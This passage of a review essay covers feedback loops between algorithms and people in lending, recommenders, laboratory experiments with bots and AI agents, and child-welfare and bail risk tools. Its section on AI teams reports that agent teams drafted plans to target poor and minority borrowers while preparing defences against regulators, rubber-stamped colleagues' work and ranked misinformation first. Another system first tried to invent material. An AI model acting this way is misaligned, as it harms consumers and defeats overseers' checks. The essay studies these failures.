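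An invented example shows how the rules can differ. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay with probability 95%, 30 with probability 70% and 50 with probability 40%. Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 320 repay with probability 95% and 80 with probability 40%. The bank's best choices are then:

| Rule | Share of A with loans | Share of B with loans | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
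| Profit only | 20% | 80% | +12.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 59% | +15.0 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −3.0 |

Under demographic parity, the bank earns so much from group B that it would rather make bad loans in group A than turn away good customers in B. Thirty of those loans go to people who will probably default, and their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. The rule treats the groups equally in the current round but leaves the smaller group with lower scores for the next.

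Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When the lender's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, while equal opportunity and pure profit-seeking did not. They calculated expected values for a single round rather than running random simulations.

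The harm disappeared when Liu and colleagues assumed that a default costs the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan. In the invented example, such a bank would comply with demographic parity by cutting group B's loans to 20%, and A's average score would rise by 12.75 points. With the original bank, demographic parity would still raise A's average by 11 points if a default lowered the borrower's score by 100 points instead of 150. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays.

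### Lending over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues extended this model to many rounds in 2020. A Google blog post about their simulation software, *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), describes a bank that lends for 100 steps. Chance determines whether each borrower repays, and the outcome changes their score before they apply again. The post does not give the number of runs.

Over many rounds, the equal opportunity rule gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans but also widened the gap in credit scores between the groups, although it had looked harmless in Liu and colleagues' credit data. Srinivasan notes that whether the rule looks better or worse than profit-seeking depends on whether one measures loans or credit scores. This is the problem of choosing a value function before running the simulation, and neither measure covers what borrowers did with the money.

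The simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it overall. Suppose it lends to 80% of the good payers in each group in the first year and 40% in the second. If group 1 has 100 good payers in the first year and 20 in the second, 73% of them get loans over the two years. If group 2 has 20 and then 100, only 47% do, a gap that an auditor would miss by checking each year separately.

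Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask the opposite question: could a fairer rule turn out better for the bank as well? Their bank chooses cutoffs that minimise

(1 − λ) · (bank's loss) + λ · (unfairness)

where λ is the weight on fairness. On the original data, a larger λ always costs the bank something. The researchers then let the loans change people's scores and apply the same cutoffs to the new population.

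Lending to someone at the bank's break-even point earns nothing on average now, but it can pay off later. Rejecting her would leave her score at the break-even point. If she gets the loan and repays it, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer. If she defaults, her score falls, and the bank can reject her next time at no cost.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this for a rule that protects the worse-off group without reducing loans to anyone. Suppose lending at the break-even point leaves disadvantaged applicants in a state that costs the bank less than rejection would. Then for any weight on fairness below some positive level, a larger weight would leave both the bank and the applicants at least as well off, and one of them better off. A rule that aims to close the gap between groups may reduce loans to the advantaged group, so the result also requires the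 bank to gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. In tests on credit score data, small weights on fairness were indeed worse than larger ones when rejections cost the bank nothing.

The result changes if the bank counts errors instead of money. If the bank accepts an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, its decision has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the loan leaves her with a 20% chance of repaying, the bank rejects her next time and has a 20% chance of being wrong, so its accuracy has improved because she is worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues show that such gains can occur under both kinds of fairness rule, so a bank's falling error rate does not show that its customers are doing well.

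### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Someone who watches a film because a platform put it at the top of the page leaves the same record as someone who searched for it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a platform that keeps training on such records.

Each simulated community has 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrive in every round. Users know most of an item's value to them in advance, on average 98%. Each user then picks the unused item with the highest value of

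(expected enjoyment) × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

In this model, an item's position strongly affects whether a user chooses it. She will choose the tenth item over the first only if she expects to enjoy it more than 6.3 times as much. The researchers report that their results also held for other versions of this choice rule.

They compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by how well item attributes matched a user's profile, one by what a user's friends had chosen, and one by matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. The other two, a random recommender and an ideal one given everyone's true tastes, served as benchmarks. They averaged all results over ten sets of random draws.

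To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues divided the number of items two users had both consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 25 in common score 25/75, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable because people share tastes, so they compared each score with the score under ideal recommendations.

When the platform trained its recommender once, after 50 rounds, similar users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained in every round after the first ten, all the recommenders except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted. This excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Among randomly paired users, the popularity recommender had the largest effect and attribute matching had the smallest.

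Users who enjoyed their items less also tended to resemble their nearest neighbour more, which Chaney and colleagues take as a sign that conformity can harm some users. But poor recommendations might leave someone with unusual tastes consuming the same popular items as everyone else, and the poor fit would then explain both the low enjoyment and the similarity. Similarity between users is also a weak guide to which items succeed. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

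In a preliminary test, the researchers weighted the training records differently to correct for the influence of past recommendations. This reduced the excess similarity and increased enjoyment, which suggests that the problem is how the platform interprets its data.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The existence of a feedback loop is a sturdier finding than any claim about whom it harms:

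| Result | Still holds | Changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols concentrate in areas that already have many records | With either a fixed 20% rise in crimes found or detection that depends on the number of officers | If patrols deter enough crime |
| Patrols shift towards Black neighbourhoods | For aggravated assault in Baltimore | For all recorded crime in Baltimore |
| Demographic parity lowers a disadvantaged group's scores | If a default costs the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan | If a default costs it ten times as much |
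| A fairer lending rule costs the bank money | If applicants' scores stay fixed | If loans improve later applications enough |
| Recommenders make users too alike | With other assumptions about the effect of list position | If the platform trains only once |

The studies in each domain share some behavioural assumptions, so agreement among their results does not test those assumptions. The policing simulations all leave out deterrence. In the lending models above, rejected applicants keep returning to the same bank. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, instead lets applicants leave after repeated denials that they consider unjust, or after seeing what happens to their peers.

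A group's average score can be misleading when some applicants leave. If half of a group has a score of 500 and the other half 700, the average is 600. If half of the low scorers stop applying to the bank, the average among the remaining applicants rises to 633, although nobody's score has improved.

Chaney and colleagues can say that users became more alike than they should have because the recommendation model keeps tastes fixed. If people come to like what they watch, the ideal recommendations change with their habits. A platform could then make its users much more alike without the results showing any loss of enjoyment.

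## Laboratory experiments with people, bots and teams of AI agents

The simulations of policing, lending and recommendation had to rely on assumptions about how people respond to an algorithm. In a laboratory, researchers can put people and programs in the same group and record what the people do. Because the researchers control the group's makeup, they can tell whether it affects the results.

### Noisy bots in a colouring game

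Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, put simple bots into groups of people solving a puzzle together. Twenty players formed a network, and each chose green, orange or purple. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours' colours, and they had five minutes. Each could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time.

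Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions. In 180 sessions, three bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to the least common colour among its neighbours, unless it already had that colour. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time, which the researchers call noise. The bots occupied the three positions with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or three random ones. Players did not know about the bots. The bots were static artifacts because their rule never changed, while the people could adapt to them.

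Their supplementary information gives the share of games solved and the median time, with unsolved games counted as 300 seconds:

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |

Groups without bots solved 67% of their games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Only the groups whose bots had 10% noise and the most neighbours did significantly better (p = 0.015). With nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time, but a single test across all the groups also showed a difference (p = 0.024). The groups whose bots had 30% noise and the fewest neighbours had an even shorter median time, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and chance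 could explain the result.

Noise helps because a group can get stuck on a clash between two neighbours that neither can fix alone. Suppose a green player has three neighbours, one of each colour. Whichever colour she picks, she will clash with one of them. If her green neighbour is in the same position, neither gains by switching, and a bot without noise would stay green until a neighbour changed colour. A random switch may cause more clashes at first, but it gives other players a reason to switch too, which can free the colour that the stuck pair needs. Bots with 10% noise picked a random colour about every 15 seconds, which was enough to break deadlocks. Well-connected bots with 30% noise also broke them, but created too many new clashes.

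The bots also changed how people played with one another. In groups without bots, people increased their own clashes in about 4% of the choices where they could have done so. Well-connected bots without noise made people less random, and deadlocks lasted longer. Well-connected bots with 10% noise made central players more random and players at the edge less random, which shortened deadlocks even between people who had no bot as a neighbour.

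Groups whose bots had 10% noise solved the puzzle at about 1.7 times the rate of groups whose bots had none, averaged over the bots' positions and adjusted for the difficulty of the network. An auditor who tested the bots one at a time, counting the clashes each left with its neighbours, would choose the bot without noise. This supports the claim by Osoba and colleagues that good parts do not guarantee a good system. It is stronger evidence than their child-welfare example because Shirado and Christakis randomly assigned people to groups and varied the bots.

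Noise did little harm in this game because a wrong colour wasted only a few seconds and was easy to reverse. A fraud score that flagged one claim in ten at random would send investigators after honest people. A milder form of noise may still help an agency, such as the earlier rule that caseworkers must follow at least one flag in twenty, which lets them regain trust in a good score.

In a follow-up with 340 more people, players knew which of their neighbours were bots. They took longer, 153 seconds compared with 103, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots have the same effect when people can identify them, but 20 sessions are too few to establish this.

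Bots can also change who interacts with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people play a public-goods game, in which players decide whether to bear a cost to benefit others. Cooperation in such games usually declines over time, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners.

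### Learning a bias from a biased system

People can also pick up an artifact's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces in the set were more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers then answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets.

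The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers are random except that 53% are "more sad", a network that always says "more sad" matches 53% of them, while one that guesses at random matches only half. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this bias, it said "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

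Next, 50 new people did the face task. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with the network, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, and 61.4% in the last 50 trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer on each trial, so they were not simply copying it.

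Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, and some groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Increase in "more sad" answers | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

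Whether people gave way in a disagreement depended mostly on whether they believed the other answer came from an AI. The change in their own judgement depended both on the answers they saw and on whether those answers were labelled as an AI's. The people whose answers replaced the network's had learned from the first group and answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time. They passed the bias on without significantly increasing it.

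Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train a new network on the answers of people the first network had influenced. Their experiment covered one pass of the loop, in which the bias rose from 3.1 points above an even split in the first group to 6.3 points in the people who worked with the network. If every pass doubled the bias, almost all answers would soon be "more sad". A longer experiment might have found a limit, though, because people also corrected themselves when they worked alone. The first group's bias fell from 6.7 points in the first quarter of their trials to 1.9 points in the rest.

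In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After they worked with an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An agency that asked its caseworkers whether a biased score had affected their judgement might therefore be wrongly reassured.

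The third task used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When prompted for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing such pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these changes lasted.

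### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

The bots in the colouring game followed a one-line rule. Experiments since 2025 have used language models, which read what others have done and respond to it. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing mixed groups with all-human and all-AI groups while holding everything else constant.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports a benefit from mixing people with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash in a word-guessing game. In the mixed games, either a person or the model, chosen at random, played each of the ten rounds. No one played more than one round of the same game or knew that some guesses might come from AI, so people had little opportunity to learn how to work with it.

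*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied teams of three in a ten-minute text discussion. One or two members could be AI agents, programmed to be either supportive or contrarian, and everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Stuart. The study reports that the agents' personas changed how teams worked even when people did not detect them.

People had longer to adapt in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an experiment in which 240 people chose routes over 40 rounds in September 2026. They were split across 24 virtual rooms of 20 drivers, each including 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents. People knew that some drivers were AI, but not which ones or how many. Given the same warning, people took the less-crowded road and agents avoided it.

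The number of agents matters in such a game because copies of one model may all react alike. If 15 agents take the same road, the other five players cannot balance the traffic, whereas 15 people can still offset five agents that do so. The study's main measure was therefore the change in imbalance for every five people replaced by agents. However, the rooms with more places for people filled up first, so early arrivals were more likely to play with few agents. Any difference between the rooms could partly reflect who arrived early, and the authors warn against drawing firm causal conclusions.

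### Teams of AI agents compared with single agents

Großmann's argument that aligned agents can form a harmful group lacked a direct test. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing one. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams whose agents all ran on the same language model. They defined alignment as following Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

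In ten tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. Each task was based on a case in which a United States agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits by 25% and mentioned that poorer and minority customers brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent because they refinanced and paid late fees. A single agent refused to help the bank target these customers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. A team wrote a plan to find them by postcode and prepared paperwork to defend the bank against regulators.

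The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories attracted more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goals better than single agents but followed the constitution less well. Seven language models graded the consultancy proposals on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap was due to refusals, which counted as highly ethical and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

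Leaving out refusals could still distort the comparison, because single agents may refuse the worst requests and answer only the milder ones. But the gap also appeared within individual scenarios, such as plans to grow a social media app, where single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41.

The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from a team. To avoid rewarding cautious wording, they told the raters to judge what would happen if a client carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the language models' scores of 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were online workers, not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure how much raters agreed.

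### How the teams lost sight of the constraints

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and propose two main explanations. The first is that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with a broad role in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those asked only for a financial projection or a web search usually did not. The coal miners in the Tavistock study had a similar problem, since each group did only its own task and left problems for the next group.

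The other explanation is that agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, agents stopped emailing colleagues who objected or refused, so the objections often didn't reach the agent writing the final proposal. In the software teams, agents needed a colleague's approval for their work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. One agent wrote a balanced method for ranking articles, then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Similarly, when reviewers copy the proposer in Wang's simulation, agreement becomes more common but the decisions get worse.

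One news recommender shows how a constraint can disappear between two agents. The team's documentation gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but its program ranked articles by

0.7 · (misinformation score) + 0.3 · (confidence)

The articles most likely to be false therefore came first, and 88% of the recommendations were misinformation. A single agent instead multiplied each article's engagement score by 1 − 0.7 · (misinformation risk), and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation. The team's formula would make sense for ranking articles for fact-checkers to examine, so the team may have misunderstood the task rather than decided to put views ahead of accuracy. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of skill can also produce a misaligned result.

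These explanations come from reading transcripts, which can suggest a cause but not isolate it. An experiment could test the first explanation by giving the same team the same narrow tasks, with and without the full ethical instructions in each task. If the gap shrank when every agent had the instructions, that would support the explanation.

### Which models and teams showed the gap

The researchers repeated the comparison with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The next table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

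| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The new model nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents in two settings. In news recommendation, it improved both equally, so the gap remained. A better model can make a team safer without changing the team's structure, but a developer cannot tell in which tasks this will happen by testing the model on its own.

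Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification, teams did worse than single agents in only a few scenarios.

The researchers also tried 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents. Some had a hierarchy, some sent everything through a central agent, and others had a flat or random structure. These differences had little effect on the gap. Instructions mattered more. Teams scored lower on ethics when more of their agents were told to ignore it.

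Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's specification when it works alone but not when it works in a team. They do not equate following a specification with being ethical. They designed the tasks to put profit in conflict with ethics, so the size of the gap between solo and team behaviour is weak evidence about teams doing routine work.

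### Rules and roles for AI teams

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) treats the structure of a team as a way to make it safer. It describes a system in which agents with separate roles write documents. One agent drafts the text, another checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software enforces these limits, so the third agent could not look at the sources even if it tried.

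Across 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Quality scores rose by 79% on average between the first draft and the accepted one, after about four rounds of revision. In one case, the system could complete its assignment only by inventing material. It tried to do so at first, but after five rounds it refused and suggested alternatives.

Waites describes these results as observations, not a controlled experiment. All the agents ran on one family of models, and there was no comparison with a single agent that revised its own drafts. The rise in quality is partly a result of the system's design, because it accepts a draft only once its reviewers are satisfied. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, which is an unusual complication.

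Dividing up information seems to have helped Waites's system but harmed the teams that Shen and colleagues studied. This may be because Waites's reviewers each saw a whole draft and had one standard to enforce, while many of the consultancy's agents saw only a fragment of the problem and had no duty to consider ethics. The power to reject work is not enough, since reviewers in the software teams had it but rarely used it well. The 90 versions of the consultancy do not show whether this explanation is right, because they varied the team's size, roles and lines of communication, but not whether a reviewer had the duty and power to block a proposal.

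In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose going further by giving AI agents something like a legal system. A "governance graph" would specify who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. They aim to make following the rules an agent's best option even if its training has not made it trustworthy. The paper develops the theory, and a companion study applies it to a simulated market in which AI agents might collude against consumers. The system's success depends largely on whether the monitors can recognise a violation. In the bank example, a plan full of compliance paperwork might pass a check that looked only for missing documents.

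### What changes over months and years

The colouring game lasted five minutes and the road game 40 rounds. In the earlier illustration, a new caseworker had to follow 40 flags before relying fully on a fairly accurate score, which takes eight weeks at one flag per working day. A laboratory experiment can present 40 flags in an afternoon, but that is too short for a manager to set a new target after a bad year, or for experienced staff to leave because of it.

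People in an organisation can also get rid of a tool they dislike. In the colouring game, players were less satisfied with noisy bots as neighbours, although these bots could help the group. The players could not remove the bots, and the game ended before they could have complained to anyone. In an agency, staff might work around such a tool or persuade a manager to withdraw it, and its benefits would disappear. A bias learned from an AI could also fade after a week or become part of how staff train newcomers.

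Teams made up only of AI agents contain no people who adapt. The agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments responded to one another's emails during a task, but each run started afresh with the same model, so no agent's trust in a colleague changed from one proposal to the next. The experiments therefore test how a team divides and checks its work, not how an organisation adapts to its tools. AI agents can't simply replace people in a test of how an organisation adapts, because the two may react differently, as they did to the warning in the road game. Agents may also behave differently in larger groups and over longer periods, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

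At a real bank, employees would read the consultancy's proposal. A loan officer might notice that the plan targets poor neighbourhoods and reject it. But after a year of sound proposals, the same officer might approve such a plan without reading past the summary.

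## Field studies of organisations that use algorithms

Child welfare offices, courts and police forces have used mostly fixed algorithms for years, so staff have had time to change how they respond to them. Researchers have used records from several of these organisations to study them. They can rarely assign people to different conditions as they would in a laboratory, so many studies isolate the algorithm's effect by relying on an accident, such as a software fault or an arbitrary cutoff.

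### Overrides at a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate it. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) describe how they helped develop the tool and how staff used it.

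The tool uses county records on matters such as earlier referrals, public benefits, jail and mental health care, but not the allegation itself, to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also estimated the chance of another referral if the county did not investigate. Screeners see a score from 1 to 20. A removal score of 18 or more makes the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor can still decide against an investigation.

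Chouldechova and colleagues examined 11,157 referrals made after the launch. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins, and the rate varied between supervisors. The county investigated more than a quarter of the reports at every score. Screeners had to rate each child's risk and safety before they saw the score, and their decisions followed these ratings much more closely than the score.

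Osoba and colleagues treat the overrides as a failure of transmission between the algorithm and the staff. They call it an "impedance mismatch", after the signal loss where two unlike electrical components meet, and suggest causes such as distrust of the technology or an opaque model. They describe the override rate as higher than justified, but add in a footnote that the effects of discretion are not necessarily good or bad.

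Chouldechova and colleagues found the overrides hard to explain, but gave several reasons why some might have been right. A screener may hear something on the phone that is not in any county database. After the period covered by the tool's training data, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse. A new state hotline also sent the county calls that it handled differently. The researchers had also discovered mistakes in their original tests. Siblings from one referral could appear in both the training data and the test data, which made the tool look more accurate than it was.

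### When the displayed score was wrong

The county later found that some of the software's database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes", so the tool sometimes displayed a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed the tool's errors, by recalculating what each score should have been and comparing it with the displayed score.

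The data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. They exclude reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those cases.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score made them mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score made them mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
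| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |

The tool changed which referrals the county investigated. The county still investigated about 45% of them, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more, but it chose more of those with high scores and fewer of those with low scores. Staff also resisted many of the scoring errors. Among referrals displayed with the same mid-range score, they were about twice as likely to investigate those whose score was too low as they were to investigate the others.

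The later outcomes support their judgement. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigating social workers do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the referrals that the fault had wrongly made mandatory. Many of these may have been close to the cutoff anyway, because most of the errors were small.

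The fault was also not random. Screeners could open the same records the tool had misread, so the error may have been unusually easy to catch when a family's long history had turned into zeros. This might explain the odd result that, among referrals where investigation should have been mandatory, staff were as likely to investigate when the displayed score was much too low as when it was correct. If the displayed score made no difference to these referrals, it is unclear why the county investigated more of them once it had the tool.

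De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that staff caught errors partly because they could still see the original records and had learned the job before there was a score. They do not know whether people hired later would catch as many. Experience does seem to matter. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to screen in a referral, even after allowing for the score.

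### What an override rate can tell an agency

Supervisors can have the same override rate whether their overrides are accurate or random. Suppose a tool flags 100 referrals for investigation, 25 of them wrongly, and supervisors override 25 flags. If they override exactly the wrong ones, they spare 25 families a needless investigation. If they choose at random, they drop about 19 referrals that needed an investigation and send investigators to about 19 families who did not need one.

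An agency therefore has to know whether staff override wrong flags more often than correct ones. In Allegheny County they did, by a modest margin. Staff overrode 43% of the flags caused by the fault and 34% of all mandatory flags. The 34% is higher than the earlier figure of nearly one in four, probably because De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded cases where staff had no discretion.

The fault also complicates the diagnosis by Osoba and colleagues. They blamed the overrides on the connection between the algorithm and staff, but those overrides date from the same period as the wrong scores, so some of the trouble came from the connection between the county's databases and the algorithm. The scoring rule never changed, and an audit that ran it on correct records would have found nothing wrong.

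Both studies describe the tool's first version. The researchers began rebuilding it in April 2017 and planned to flag the riskiest 25% of referrals as mandatory, up from 15%. The county replaced the first version in late 2018, so neither override rate describes the hotline's current practice. A lower cutoff would probably produce more overrides even if staff behaved as before, because the additional flags would be for less risky families.

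### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In 2011 a Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges received the tool's estimate of how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, but they could still decide as they liked. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases.

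Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as the judges returned to their old habits. With the additional releases, more defendants failed to appear in court or committed crimes while they waited for trial.

The decline resembles the drift towards disuse in the caseworker model, where false alarms gradually reduce trust. But judges might also have lost interest once the law was no longer new, whatever the quality of the scores. A falling rate of use is consistent with both explanations.

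Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends between regions. A 2019 study of Kentucky by Alex Albright, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that the racial gap widened because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and because judges more often overrode a low or moderate score when the defendant was black. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the first reason is a regional difference. If only the judges in mostly white counties become more lenient, the statewide gap grows even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike.

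### Virginia's judges follow the score selectively

Virginia planned its risk score for nonviolent offenders in 1994 but did not introduce it statewide until July 2002. Offenders who score below a cutoff are recommended for diversion, an alternative punishment such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the score's effect in two ways.

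The study first compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, but only those below the cutoff were recommended for diversion. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges were therefore paying attention to the recommendation, although fewer than half of all offenders recommended for diversion were diverted.

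Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect on the whole system by comparing the change among offenders who were eligible for the score with the change among those who were not. Incarceration of eligible offenders did not fall, because judges had become more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers, and these changes cancelled out. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although better targeting should have reduced it.

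Their main explanation is that judges wanted something the score did not measure. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the score counts youth against them, while courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Judges often gave young offenders a lighter sentence despite a high score. The researchers simulated what would have happened to offenders under 23, relative to older ones, if judges had always followed the recommendations:

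| Change for young offenders relative to older ones | With judges' discretion | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Many of these overrides were errors as predictions of crime, but they were also a safeguard against jailing teenagers for being young. An agency cannot say whether its override rate is too high until it has decided which value it is pursuing.

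Judges' discretion worked less well for racial equality. The score had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. Judges there sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

A second score, for sex offenders, could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%, but sentences fell on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score helped protect judges from public anger if someone they released reoffended, because they could point to an official assessment. This explanation is a hypothesis based partly on interviews with judges, but it fits a pattern in which people rely on a score selectively, when it protects them.

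The 2019 paper also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky. The abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 published version omits this finding and adds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

These results suggest that simulations can mislead when they assume people will follow an algorithm's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who calculated that an algorithm making pretrial detention decisions could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. The Virginia results do not refute this, because they concern a different decision in a different place. But the calculation assumed that the algorithm would replace the judge, whereas judges in Virginia still made the decisions. A model of a court like Virginia's would need judges whose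 response to the score depends on the defendant's age and the judge's own exposure to blame, rather than a single probability of following the score.

### Pennsylvania and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some judges ignore a tool from the start. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool. In her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she says the most common reason for ignoring it was that judges did not find it helpful. This was partly because people outside the court had adapted to the tool before the judges did. Over years of public hearings, activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove the most controversial parts, including the display of risk scores to judges, which left the judges with little to use.

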